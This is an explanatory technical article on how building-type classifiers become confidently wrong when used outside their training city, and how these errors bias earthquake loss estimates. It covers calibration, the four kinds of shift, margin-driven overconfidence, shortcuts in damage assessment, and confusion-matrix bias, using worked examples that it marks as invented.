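# Confident misclassification outside the training population and the bias it causes in risk models

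## From a classifier's label to a risk estimate

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. These examples come from a particular set of cases, called the training population, such as the buildings of one city, a single fish stock, or the patients of one hospital. Users often want to apply the classifier to a different set of cases, called the target population. On those cases it can assign the wrong class and give that class a high probability, which is called confident misclassification.

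Confident misclassification does the most harm where nobody reads the labels one by one. A risk model takes thousands or millions of labels as input and returns a total, such as the expected cost of an earthquake. Scattered mistakes partly cancel in that total, but consistent ones, such as repeatedly mistaking concrete for brick, bias it.

### Why analysts let a program classify buildings

An estimate of earthquake losses starts from an exposure model, which is an inventory of the buildings at risk with their number, location, type and value. Silva, Brzev and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Building Classification System for Multi-hazard Risk Assessment* that classifying every building in a large study may cost too much. They also mention a survey on foot in Cali, Colombia, that covered more than 30,000 buildings. For the European risk model, analysts instead inferred the most probable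 building types from census records, which was cheaper.

A third way is for a person to inspect buildings in street photographs instead of on site. This still takes a great deal of manual work, which *Automating building typology identification for seismic risk assessment using deep learning* (2025) gives as its reason for using a neural network on the photographs.

A classifier can greatly reduce the labelling needed. *Bottom-up building exposure modeling with multimodal earth vision* (Aravena Pelizari, Geiß and Taubenböck, 2026) describes an exposure model of Santiago de Chile, an earthquake-prone metropolitan area of seven million people. Models developed with labels for 24,263 points in the city classified more than 1.4 million points, roughly sixty for every label. The models assign five attributes, including height, roof shape and the material that holds the building up. Only about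 161,000 of the points had a street photograph. For the others, the models used an aerial image, a map of surface heights and the photographs of nearby buildings.

### One building, from photograph to loss

Take an imaginary one-storey brick house in Santiago. The network receives a photograph of its façade and computes one number for each class on its list, the class score. Suppose the list has four materials, and the scores are 5 for unreinforced masonry, 2 for confined masonry (brick walls held in by reinforced concrete members), 1.5 for reinforced concrete and 0 for wood. Scores have no natural unit. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

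pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes on the list. The four exponentials are 148.4, 7.4, 4.5 and 1.0, which add to 161.3. Dividing each by that sum gives 92% for unreinforced masonry, 4.6% for confined masonry, 2.8% for reinforced concrete and 0.6% for wood. Aravena Pelizari and colleagues take the class with the highest softmax output as the label. The classifier's confidence is the probability of that class, 92% for this house.

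Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A class that leads another by 3 gets about 20 times its probability, whether the scores are 5 and 2 or 105 and 102. The probabilities always add up to one over the classes on the list, so if the list has no "something else" class, the model assigns no probability to that possibility.

The label now has to go into a form that a risk model can use. Most of the standard tools here come from the Global Earthquake Model (GEM) Foundation. Its building taxonomy describes a building by a string of codes for its attributes. The first widely used version, finished in 2012, had 13 attributes. Silva and colleagues extended it into GED4ALL, which has 14 and also covers hazards such as floods and fire. In the GEM Foundation's *Overview* of its current vulnerability model, CR/LFINF/CDL+ERL/H:3/RES means a three-storey residential building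 with a reinforced concrete frame and infill walls, designed to a low building code and with low earthquake resistance. The string for the brick house would start with MUR, for unreinforced masonry, and include H:1, for its single storey.

Each entry in the GEM Foundation's *Global Exposure Model*, which covers 215 countries and territories, describes a group of similar buildings at one location. It lists the number of buildings and occupants, the floor area, the replacement cost and the taxonomy string. A separate file for each country links each string to a vulnerability function.

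A vulnerability function is a curve that gives the expected loss of a building type at each level of shaking. It expresses the loss as a loss ratio, the repair cost divided by the replacement cost. One common way of building the curve starts from fragility functions, which give the probability that a building reaches or exceeds a given state of damage. The GEM Foundation's *Fragility Models* defines four such states, from slight (minor cracking) to complete (at or near collapse), and uses this formula:

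P(damage ≥ i | shaking) = Φ( (ln shaking − ln θᵢ) / β )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θᵢ is the level of shaking at which half the buildings of the type reach state i, and β measures how widely buildings and earthquakes vary around that value. Subtracting the probability of reaching the next state from the probability of reaching a given state gives the probability of being in exactly that state. The expected loss ratio is the sum over the four states of each state's probability times its mean loss ratio. The GEM Foundation's *Vulnerability Models* lists these mean loss ratios as 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 1.00.

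An older GEM Foundation table, *Unreinforced masonry solid clay bricks*, has the values needed for the house. For one storey, θ is 0.52, 0.97, 1.34 and 1.66 g for the four states, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and β is 0.57. The measure of shaking is the peak acceleration of a simple oscillator that swings once every 0.3 seconds, which represents a low, stiff building. At 1 g, the sum is as follows.

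| Damage state | Probability | Mean loss ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Slight | 36% | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Moderate | 22% | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| Extensive | 12% | 0.60 | 0.070 |
| Complete | 18% | 1.00 | 0.185 |
| Expected loss ratio | | | about 0.31 |

If the house costs $50,000 to replace, the expected repair bill is about $15,000, a loss ratio of about 0.3. At half the shaking, the loss ratio falls to about 0.06. For an earthquake scenario, the GEM Foundation's OpenQuake software repeats this kind of calculation for every entry in the exposure model, drawing a loss ratio for each entry in each simulated pattern of shaking.

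After the house is photographed, the calculation takes no further information from the building itself and uses the taxonomy string to select a curve. The GEM Foundation warns users to apply its functions only to buildings that match the material, structural system, height and code level behind each curve. A wrong label violates that condition, but the software still runs normally.

### What a façade shows of a structure

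A wrong label can matter for earthquake risk because, according to Silva and colleagues, a building's material and structural system are among the best available indicators of its vulnerability. An earthquake pushes a building sideways, which pulls parts of its walls apart. Brick and mortar carry weight well but are weak when pulled, and an unreinforced wall has nothing else to carry the load once cracks open. Reinforced concrete contains steel bars that carry the pull, and a well-detailed frame can bend a long way before it fails.

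Engineers designed many older concrete frames to carry only weight, and those can perform poorly in earthquakes, which is why the taxonomy also records code level and earthquake-resistant design. Still, a loss model is unreliable if it confuses unreinforced masonry with reinforced concrete on a large scale. About 26% of the world's buildings are unreinforced masonry, according to the GEM Foundation.

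The façade usually hides a building's structure. Builders in many countries fill concrete frames with brick, so a brick wall may support the house or only fill a frame, and plaster hides both kinds of wall. Surveyors using the taxonomy record only the material that resists sideways load. The GEM Foundation's *Material of the lateral load-resisting system* gives the example of a building whose weight rests mostly on a wood or steel frame, but which counts as unreinforced masonry because brick walls take most of the sideways load. Allen, Charleson and colleagues, in *Unknown material MAT99*, reserve that code for cases where the material is unclear, hidden or undocumented.

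A classifier therefore works from clues that go along with the structure, such as the number of storeys, the shape of the roof and the style of the street. The Santiago labels also rest on clues, because they follow criteria that local structural engineers and image analysts agreed a person could judge by eye. The accuracy that Aravena Pelizari and colleagues measure is thus agreement with a trained reading of images. That is a sensible target, but it can differ from what an engineer would find on opening up the wall.

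The clues are also local. The Santiago network can classify a building fairly well from photographs of its neighbours alone, because nearby buildings share a history of urban growth, past disasters, regulations and incomes, and that history differs from city to city.

### Calibration

The 92% confidence attached to the brick house is useful as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. An analyst cannot check this from one building, because a single label is either right or wrong. Instead, the analyst takes a set of cases with known classes, sorts them into groups of similar confidence, and compares each group's mean confidence with its share of correct labels.

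Here is an invented example with 1,000 buildings in a target city.

| Confidence group | Buildings | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 200 | 60% | 65% | −5 |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Above 90% | 500 | 96% | 78% | +18 |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 73% | +11 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, with each group weighted by its number of cases:

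ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | confidence_b − accuracy_b |

n_b is the number of cases in group b, and N is the total number of cases. For the table, the sum is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 13 percentage points. The signed form, mean confidence minus accuracy, is 11 points because the first group's difference is negative. A positive signed value means overconfidence.

ECE depends somewhat on how the analyst chooses the groups. It considers only the top class, so it doesn't measure which wrong classes buildings were assigned to, and a loss estimate depends heavily on those assignments. Most importantly, ECE describes only the cases used to compute it, so a low ECE on held-out buildings from the training city is evidence of good calibration only for that city.

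### Four ways a target population can differ

What can change between one city and the next? There are four possibilities, and they call for different remedies.

Under input shift, also called covariate shift, the cases look different from those in the training data, but the same appearance still implies the same class. Suppose concrete apartment blocks in the target city have tiled façades, which are rare in the training city. A tiled block of that shape is concrete in both cities, but the training data contained few examples from which the classifier could learn this.

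In class-mix shift, or label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the appearance of each class stays the same. Suppose that a fifth of unreinforced masonry houses and a fifth of confined masonry houses have a plaster front that hides the wall. If confined houses outnumber unreinforced ones nine to one, a plastered house has a 10% probability of being unreinforced, but if the two are equally common, the probability is 50%. A classifier that learned from the first mix will still assign 10% when it is used on the second. Resampling can cause the same kind of shift within a single town. Aravena Pelizari and colleagues dropped about 15% of their labelled examples to even out the classes before dividing the rest into training and test data, so the mix in their test data differs from the mix in their original sample.

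Meaning shift (concept shift) is more troublesome. It occurs when the same appearance implies a different class for a reason other than a difference in the class mix. For example, builders in one city fill concrete frames with exposed brick, while builders in another leave the concrete bare, and exposed brick appears only on load-bearing walls. Brick façades from the two cities may look identical in a photograph even though their correct labels differ.

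Finally, the target population may contain an unseen class, meaning one missing from the classifier's list. If the list is brick, concrete and wood, a house with rammed-earth walls has no correct label, but softmax will still divide 100% of the probability among those three. Incomplete lists predate neural networks. For example, HAZUS, a US building classification, left out earthen and stone construction, as Silva and colleagues note.

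Moving a classifier from one city to another probably involves several of these changes at once. Photographs alone can reveal that the inputs look unfamiliar, but someone has to check buildings on the ground to find out that a familiar-looking façade now indicates something different.

### Errors with and without a warning

Any of the four can lower accuracy, and where the errors fall on the confidence scale determines whether the user can do anything about it.

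The classifier gets 270 of the 1,000 buildings in the calibration table wrong. If the city can pay engineers to inspect 500 buildings, and sends them to the 500 with the lowest confidence, they find 160 of the errors. The other 110 are in the group with confidence above 90%, which the engineers don't inspect.

A second hypothetical classifier is also right 73% of the time, but it is calibrated. It gives 500 buildings a confidence of 96% and gets 20 of them wrong, and it gives the other 500 a confidence of 50% and gets 250 wrong. Inspecting the 500 buildings with 50% confidence finds 250 of the 270 errors and leaves 20 in the exposure model. The first classifier is equally accurate and costs the same to check, but it leaves more than five times as many errors.

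So low accuracy is manageable when low confidence comes with it. An analyst can inspect the doubtful buildings, widen the range around the loss estimate or decline to use the classifier in that city. Low accuracy with high confidence gives no occasion for any of this. (Calibration by itself is no cure, it should be said. A classifier that gave every building a confidence of 73% would be perfectly calibrated here, and its user would know that a quarter of the labels were wrong without knowing which.)

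Even a reliable warning that a label may be wrong can be lost before it reaches the risk model. If only the class with the highest softmax output is kept, two buildings assigned the same class get identical entries, even if one scored 51% and the other 99%. The columns that the GEM Foundation documents for its exposure tables include floor area and embodied carbon, but none records the confidence of the class, so an analyst who wants that number later has to store it separately.

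## Why a classifier can be wrong and confident

Several mechanisms can put a wrong label in the highest confidence group. Some come from the network itself and would exist even in the training city, while others arise only when the target city differs from it. They often act together on the same building, but each requires a different kind of check.

### Probability shared among the listed names

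*SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising classes that a model has never met, writes a softmax probability as p(y | x, y ∈ C). This is the probability of class y given the image x and given that the true class belongs to the list C. A risk model needs the probability without that second condition. The two are related as follows:

P(class k | image) = P(class k | image, class on the list) × P(class on the list | image)

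Softmax supplies only the first factor, so anyone who uses it as the final answer has set the second factor to one.

Suppose that 60% of the houses with a certain look in a target district have rammed-earth walls, and rammed earth is not on the classifier's list of materials. The classifier gives every house with that look a 92% probability of being unreinforced masonry. Even if that figure is correct among the listed materials, the actual probability is 0.92 × 0.4, or about 37%.

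The missing factor is hard to recover afterwards because softmax keeps only the differences between the scores and discards their overall level, which some methods of out-of-distribution detection use. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a case that belongs to no known class can still get high confidence if one score is much larger than the rest.

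*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measures how large the effect can be in a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle. On test images of those ten kinds, the network was right 91% of the time, with a mean confidence of 95%. On house numbers cropped from street photographs, which it could only label wrongly, its mean confidence was still 80%.

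A second network, trained on handwritten digits, had a mean confidence of 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on greyscale photographs of objects. Confidence was highest on the images that most resembled the training images. This is a problem for classifying buildings, because a house with an unlisted wall material still has a door, windows and a roof, like the houses in the training images.

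Confidence was lower on the house numbers, so it gives some information about whether an image belongs to one of the classifier's known classes. But a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) addresses the same problem in animal photographs. It combines softmax with a second measure because softmax alone cannot reliably separate known classes from unknown ones.

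### Confidence grows with distance from the boundary

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of cases where their scores are equal. The lead of the top class over another class is the margin. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) gives the confidence in terms of margins:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ))

Δⱼ is the margin over class j, and the sum runs over all classes except the top one. With two classes, a margin of 0 gives 50% confidence, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of 6 gives 99.8%.

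In a linear classifier, the margin increases in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Suppose a toy classifier chooses between masonry and concrete from the number of storeys alone, with a margin in favour of concrete equal to the number of storeys minus three. No building in the training city has more than five storeys, so confidence in concrete never exceeds 88% there. The target city has nine-storey masonry tenements, which have a margin of 6, so the classifier labels them concrete with 99.8% confidence. Confidence is calculated only from a case's distance from the boundary, so being far from the training examples does not in itself reduce it.

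Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a large family of neural networks behaves like this toy classifier for inputs that are far enough away. The family consists of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region l, its class scores are a linear function of the input:

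f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ

The matrix Vˡ has one row for each class. The theorem requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows. If this holds, then for almost every input x, there is a class k such that the probability the network gives class k on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α increases.

In the proof, the input moves outwards along a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Because the rows of Vˡ differ, one class has the highest rate for almost every x, and its margin over the others grows without limit. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a fixed number, so the margin grows more slowly but still without limit.

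An ordinary trained network should meet the condition on the rows. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound, which is a more serious limitation because pixel values run from 0 to 1. It therefore doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scale factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the training data. When they forced the pixel values back to between 0 and 1, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

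Only some architectures produce high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues also proved that these scores fade to zero far from all of the examples, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

The theorem probably matters less for buildings than it might seem to, because a façade in the next city is much closer to the training data than random noise is. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers retrained the animal and vehicle network to give equal probabilities on noise, including the most misleading noise they could find. Its mean confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on ordinary photographs of a hundred other kinds of thing.

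### How training enlarges the margin

Margins also depend on how steeply the scores rise, which results from training. Training usually reduces cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

With two classes, a correctly classified example with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127. Tripling all the scores raises the margin to 6 and cuts the loss by 98%, to 0.0025, without changing any predicted label. For a misclassified example with a margin of −2, tripling the scores raises the loss from 2.1 to 6.0. Misclassified training examples therefore limit how large the scores grow. A network large enough to fit every training example, including ambiguous and mislabelled ones, no longer has this limit and can keep reducing its loss just by becoming more confident.

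Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offered this explanation in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that drew attention to the problem. They compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one. The older network's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with depth and width, and fell with a stronger penalty on large weights. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images rose. The team did not claim to have shown causation.

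*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) later proved a version of this explanation for a linear classifier with two classes and at least as many effective parameters as training examples. The labels contain real noise, so the correct probability for a given case might be 70%, but the classifier can still fit every training label. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. The calibration error, measured here as the mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, then stays above a fixed positive value.

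If training stops at the right time, the error instead tends to zero as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and labels that follow a logistic model, and its stopping time depends on the true model, which is unknown in practice. Even a well-chosen stopping time may involve a compromise between calibration and separating the classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) shows, for a similar kind of classifier, that the two are best at different strengths of weight regularization.

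The same pattern appears in large networks. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network for 200 passes through its data and found the lowest calibration error at about the 60th. After that, accuracy improved only slightly, while calibration error rose. Images with low confidence at the 60th pass ended up with almost as much confidence as the rest, so an engineer would lose much of the information needed to find doubtful cases and inspect them first. Calibration worsened in the same way when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions.

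The developer apparently could not notice this from the training data. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks with several methods. With one of them, Muon, ECE fell almost to zero on the training images but remained high on test images. Training pushes each training example further onto the correct side of the boundary, but does not do the same for misclassified test images. Low ECE on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the classifier is calibrated, even for new buildings in the same city.

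Larger margins do not necessarily worsen calibration. *No Free Efficiency* notes that the harm comes when confidence rises faster than accuracy. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) proposes changing the training steps to address this. In a simplified version of the method, training settles where only higher confidence could reduce the loss further. In tests on a small image collection, the method improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

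Not all recent networks are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer image models and three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary test images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percentage points because its confidence was too low.

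Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on degraded versions of the images and on two harder sets of photographs. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both generations, though by less in the newer models. On one of the harder sets, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer ones, which had started out underconfident, so the rise in confidence brought them closer to their actual accuracy. A newer network may therefore be a safer choice for a new city. But none of these tests covered unseen classes or shifts in what a class means.

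### The right probability for a different city

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be badly overconfident when the mix of classes changes. Suppose 80% of the buildings in the training city are concrete and 20% are masonry. One type of façade appears on half of the concrete buildings and a tenth of the masonry ones, so it is five times as likely on a concrete building. In the target district, the façade is just as common on each kind of building, but only 10% of the buildings are concrete and the rest are masonry. These are the counts for 1,000 buildings in each place.

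| | Concrete with this façade | Masonry with this façade | Share that is concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training city | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| Target district | 50 | 90 | 36% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result without the counts. It multiplies the odds of concrete before seeing the façade by the façade's likelihood ratio, which is 5. In the training city the initial odds are 4 to 1, so the final odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. In the target district the initial odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are 5 to 9, a probability of 36%.

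The classifier will give this façade a 95% probability of being concrete in both the training city and the target district. Average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones in the training population, so good training makes every prediction reflect the training city's class mix. In the target district, the classifier labels all 140 buildings with this façade as concrete, and 90 of those labels are wrong.

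A change in class mix causes the largest errors when the photographs reveal little about the structure, because the classifier then relies more on how common each class was in its training data. If the façade were 500 times more likely on concrete, the classifier would report 99.95%, close to the correct figure of 98.2% for the district. Many buildings' structure is hidden, so these errors are a concern for earthquake models.

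No single photograph looks unusual in this example, so a method that scores each building by how unfamiliar it looks won't flag any of them. However, the façade appears on 42% of buildings in the training city and 14% in the district. This difference is a useful warning, but an analyst can't tell from the photographs alone whether the district has a different mix of classes or its builders use the façade differently.

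### The same façade with a different meaning

Now suppose builders in the two cities do have different habits. In the training city, most plastered buildings are concrete. In the target city, owners plaster masonry walls to protect them from rain and usually leave concrete bare. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Half of the concrete buildings and a tenth of the masonry ones in the training city have plaster. In the target city, a tenth of the concrete buildings and half of the masonry ones have it. Both cities are 80% concrete.

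The classifier still gives a plastered building a 95% probability of being concrete, but the correct figure in the target city is 80 out of 180, or 44%. Knowing the class mix doesn't help, because it is the same in both cities.

More photographs from the training city would not help. Two target cities could have indistinguishable photographs even though plaster covers concrete in one and masonry in the other. A classifier trained elsewhere would give the same labels in both, so it would have to be wrong in at least one. Zhao gives a formal version of this argument for cases whose appearance never occurs in the training population.

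Zhao also presents a theorem by Shai Ben-David and collaborators that shows which information is missing. For a choice between two classes, it limits the error of a classifier h in the target population:

target error(h) ≤ training-population error(h) + ½ d + λ*

d measures how much the two sets of photographs differ, based on how often pairs of classifiers disagree on each set. An analyst can estimate d without labels. λ* is the smallest error, summed over the two populations, that a single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Estimating λ* requires labels from the target city.

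Under meaning shift, λ* can be large even if d is zero. If 30% of the buildings in each city have plaster, the plastered buildings look alike, and plaster always means concrete in one city and masonry in the other, then λ* is at least 30%. The theorem gives an upper limit, so a large λ* doesn't prove that a particular classifier will fail. But with a large λ*, good results in the training city and similar photographs in the new one are not enough to show that the classifier will work there.

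### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but has no fixed connection to it. Zhao describes a model with two features. One determines the class everywhere, and the other agrees with the class with probability p, which varies from place to place. If p is 95% in the training city, a network that uses only the second feature is right 95% of the time there, and it can be perfectly calibrated. In a city where p is 60%, its confidence will still be 95%. If p is the same everywhere the training data come from, the data contain no sign that the feature is unstable.

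A network can use the source of an image as a shortcut. Suppose a survey team photographed a city's masonry districts in winter and its concrete districts in summer, with a different camera. A network could then learn to predict the material from the light. It could also use the neighbourhood as a shortcut, and there is good experimental evidence on this for buildings.

*Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines nine models that grade the damage to each building by comparing satellite images from before and after a disaster. Damage usually comes in clusters, so a model can score well by grading the neighbourhood rather than the individual building. On a standard test set of 53,850 buildings, each model correctly graded 94% to 96% of the buildings that had the same damage level as most of their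 neighbours, but missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. Only 3.6% of the test buildings had damage levels that clearly differed from their neighbours', so these failures hardly affected the overall scores.

An isolated damaged building might simply be harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, the researchers cut buildings out of the images and pasted them onto empty ground in another neighbourhood, without changing the buildings' pixels. They moved 500 buildings in each direction and left floods out of the reported results. The table shows results for seven of the nine models and for a model that receives only the building and a narrow rim around it.

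| Test | Seven existing models | Model given only the building |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged building moved among intact ones, still labelled damaged | 11–23% | 90–91% |
| Intact building moved among badly damaged ones, labelled damaged | 73–87% | 4–5% |

Traces of the cutting and pasting are unlikely to explain this, because the labels changed in both directions. Such traces might make an intact building look damaged, but they probably wouldn't make a damaged one look intact. When the researchers removed the building and left its damaged surroundings, the models still labeled 56% to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

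Ignoring the neighbourhood does not fully solve the problem. The model that received only the building had a lower overall score and still missed about four in ten of the destroyed buildings that stood among intact ones. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of such buildings in the training data and to differences in how they look. For floods, the surroundings are relevant to the correct label because the official damage scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building.

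Guo, Wan and colleagues ran three of the models on İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the February 2023 earthquakes and absent from the models' training data. Of the damaged or destroyed buildings there, 43% stood among intact neighbours, compared with 10% of the damaged buildings in the non-flood events of the test set. The three models found 1%, 31% and 32% of the 72 destroyed buildings. Combining each model with two others designed to rely on the building itself raised these figures to between 32% and 42%. The shortcut therefore explains part of the failure, but the combined models still missed most of the destroyed buildings.

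These experiments counted a building as damaged if its probability of damage was above 50%, so they mostly show wrong labels and not how confident the models were in them. The one exception is on the snowy outskirts of İslahiye, where one model labelled 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged, apparently because snow had changed the ground around them. It gave such buildings a 77% probability of damage, while the two extra models gave them 30% to 36%.

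A classifier of building materials could well have the same weakness, since the Santiago network can label a building using only photographs of its neighbours. Moving buildings between neighbourhoods, as in the damage study, would show how much its labels depend on the surrounding street.

### What would reveal each mechanism

Only some of these problems can come to light before anyone visits the target city.

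| Mechanism | What would reveal it | Labels from the target city? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen class | Engineers inspect a random sample that includes confident cases, and can record materials that are not on the list | Needed |
| Distance from the training data | A comparison of heights, shapes and image features with their range in the training data | Not needed |
| Overconfidence from training | Mean confidence above accuracy on held-out buildings from the training city | Not needed |
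| Class-mix shift | A census or survey whose class proportions differ from those in the training data | Reliable class totals are enough |
| Meaning shift | Site inspections of buildings that look familiar and have high confidence | Needed |
| Shortcut | Tests that change the surroundings but not the building, and separate accuracy figures for buildings that differ from their neighbours | Not needed for a first test |

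## How class errors become bias in a loss estimate

The risk model receives only the building's label, so the reason a classifier mistook masonry for concrete doesn't affect the loss estimate. The error in the estimated total depends on the city's true mix of buildings, how often the classifier confuses each type with another, and how differently those types fare in an earthquake. These quantities are enough to calculate the bias by hand.

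### From a confusion matrix to a mean loss

A confusion matrix is a table that gives, for each true class, the share of cases that the classifier assigns to each class on its list. Write Cₖⱼ for the share of class k that gets the label j, and pₖ for the true share of class k in the target city. On average, the share of buildings with the label j is then

qⱼ = Σₖ pₖ Cₖⱼ

Statistical offices face the same problem when they use a classifier to count households or enterprises. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) gives this formula and calls the difference between the predicted and true shares "misclassification bias".

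The risk model multiplies each predicted share by the loss ratio rⱼ of that class and adds up the results:

estimated mean loss ratio = Σⱼ qⱼ rⱼ

An invented city has 10,000 buildings that all cost the same to replace; 40% are masonry and 60% are concrete. In a certain earthquake, the mean loss ratio is 0.30 for masonry and 0.10 for concrete, so the city's true mean loss ratio is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.18. The classifier correctly identifies 60% of the masonry buildings and 95% of the concrete ones.

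| True class | Buildings | Labelled masonry | Labelled concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masonry | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Concrete | 6,000 | 300 | 5,700 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,700 (27%) | 7,300 (73%) |

With these labels, the mean loss ratio is 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.10 = 0.154, which is 14% too low. If each building costs $50,000 to replace, the model predicts a repair bill of $77 million instead of the true $90 million.

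Subtracting the true mean from the estimate gives the bias directly:

bias = Σₖ Σⱼ pₖ Cₖⱼ (rⱼ − rₖ)

Each wrong label causes an error equal to the loss ratio of the assigned class minus that of the building's real class. This error is −0.20 for each of the 1,600 missed masonry buildings and +0.20 for each of the 300 concrete buildings labelled as masonry. The 300 positive errors cancel 300 of the negative ones, and the remaining 1,300 lower the estimated average loss ratio for the city by 0.026.

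The 14% applies only to this earthquake. In a weaker one, with loss ratios of 0.06 for masonry and 0.01 for concrete, the same labels give an estimate that is 22% too low. In a very strong one, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.50, the estimate is 6% too low, because both types are heavily damaged and so confusing them matters less.

The formula also assumes that a building's chance of getting a wrong label depends only on its true class, which may well be false in a real city. Suppose half the buildings of each type stand on soft soil, which shakes harder. Masonry there has a loss ratio of 0.40, against 0.20 on firm ground, and concrete has 0.14 against 0.06, so the averages are still 0.30 and 0.10. If the classifier misses 60% of the masonry on soft soil and 20% of it on firm ground, it still finds 60% overall and the table above does not change. But the estimate is now 17% too low, because most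 of the missed masonry is on soft soil, where losses are higher. The estimate is biased in the same way if the classifier does worse on expensive buildings. An analyst who suspects either problem needs a separate confusion matrix for each soil type or price range.

### Why more buildings do not help

Only some errors average out over a large portfolio. In the example, a randomly chosen building has a 16% chance of being masonry labeled as concrete, an error of −0.20, and a 3% chance of being concrete labeled as masonry, an error of +0.20. Otherwise the error is zero. The mean error is −0.026 and the standard deviation is 0.083.

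If the errors of different buildings are independent, the average error over N buildings has a standard deviation of 0.083/√N. This is 0.026 for ten buildings, as large as the bias, about 0.0008 for 10,000 and 0.00008 for a million. The bias is −0.026 in every case, so adding buildings makes the estimate converge on the wrong value. An analyst who splits the 10,000 buildings into two random halves will get close to 0.154 from both, but this agreement is not evidence that 0.154 is right.

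The same contrast between independent and shared errors appears in other parts of an earthquake model. *Epistemic uncertainty of probabilistic building exposure compositions in scenario-based earthquake loss models* (Gómez Zapata, Pittore and colleagues, 2022) simulated a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near Valparaíso, Chile. When the shaking varied independently from place to place, the variations averaged out and the total loss hardly differed between simulations. The total varied much more when nearby places shared their variations, as they do in real earthquakes.

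Kalakonas, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Epistemic Uncertainty on the Seismic Risk*, studied the vulnerability of homes in Guatemala. Individual buildings suffer more or less damage than the vulnerability curve for their class predicts, and these differences cancel out over a whole country. But when they made all buildings in a class deviate from the curve together, the standard deviation of annual losses rose by half, and annual losses exceeded 30% of the total replacement cost only in this case. A classifier that regularly mistakes masonry for concrete also introduces an error shared by many buildings.

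### When wrong labels cancel

Wrong labels leave the total unchanged if, for every class, the expected number of cases that wrongly enter it equals the expected number that wrongly leave it, so qⱼ = pⱼ. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which deals with predicted race as a substitute for recorded race, calls this the neutrality condition.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily bring a classifier closer to this condition. The classifier in the example labels 81% of buildings correctly. Another classifier that also labels 60% of the masonry correctly, but only 73.3% of the concrete, would mislabel 1,600 buildings in each direction. Its accuracy would be only 68%, but its estimate of the city's mean loss would be exactly right.

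When there are more than two classes, classification errors can be somewhat unbalanced without biasing a loss estimate. If two building types have the same loss ratio and cost, the classifier can mistake any number of buildings of one type for the other without changing the total. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the bias. An analyst needs to know which classes the classifier confuses and how far apart their loss ratios are.

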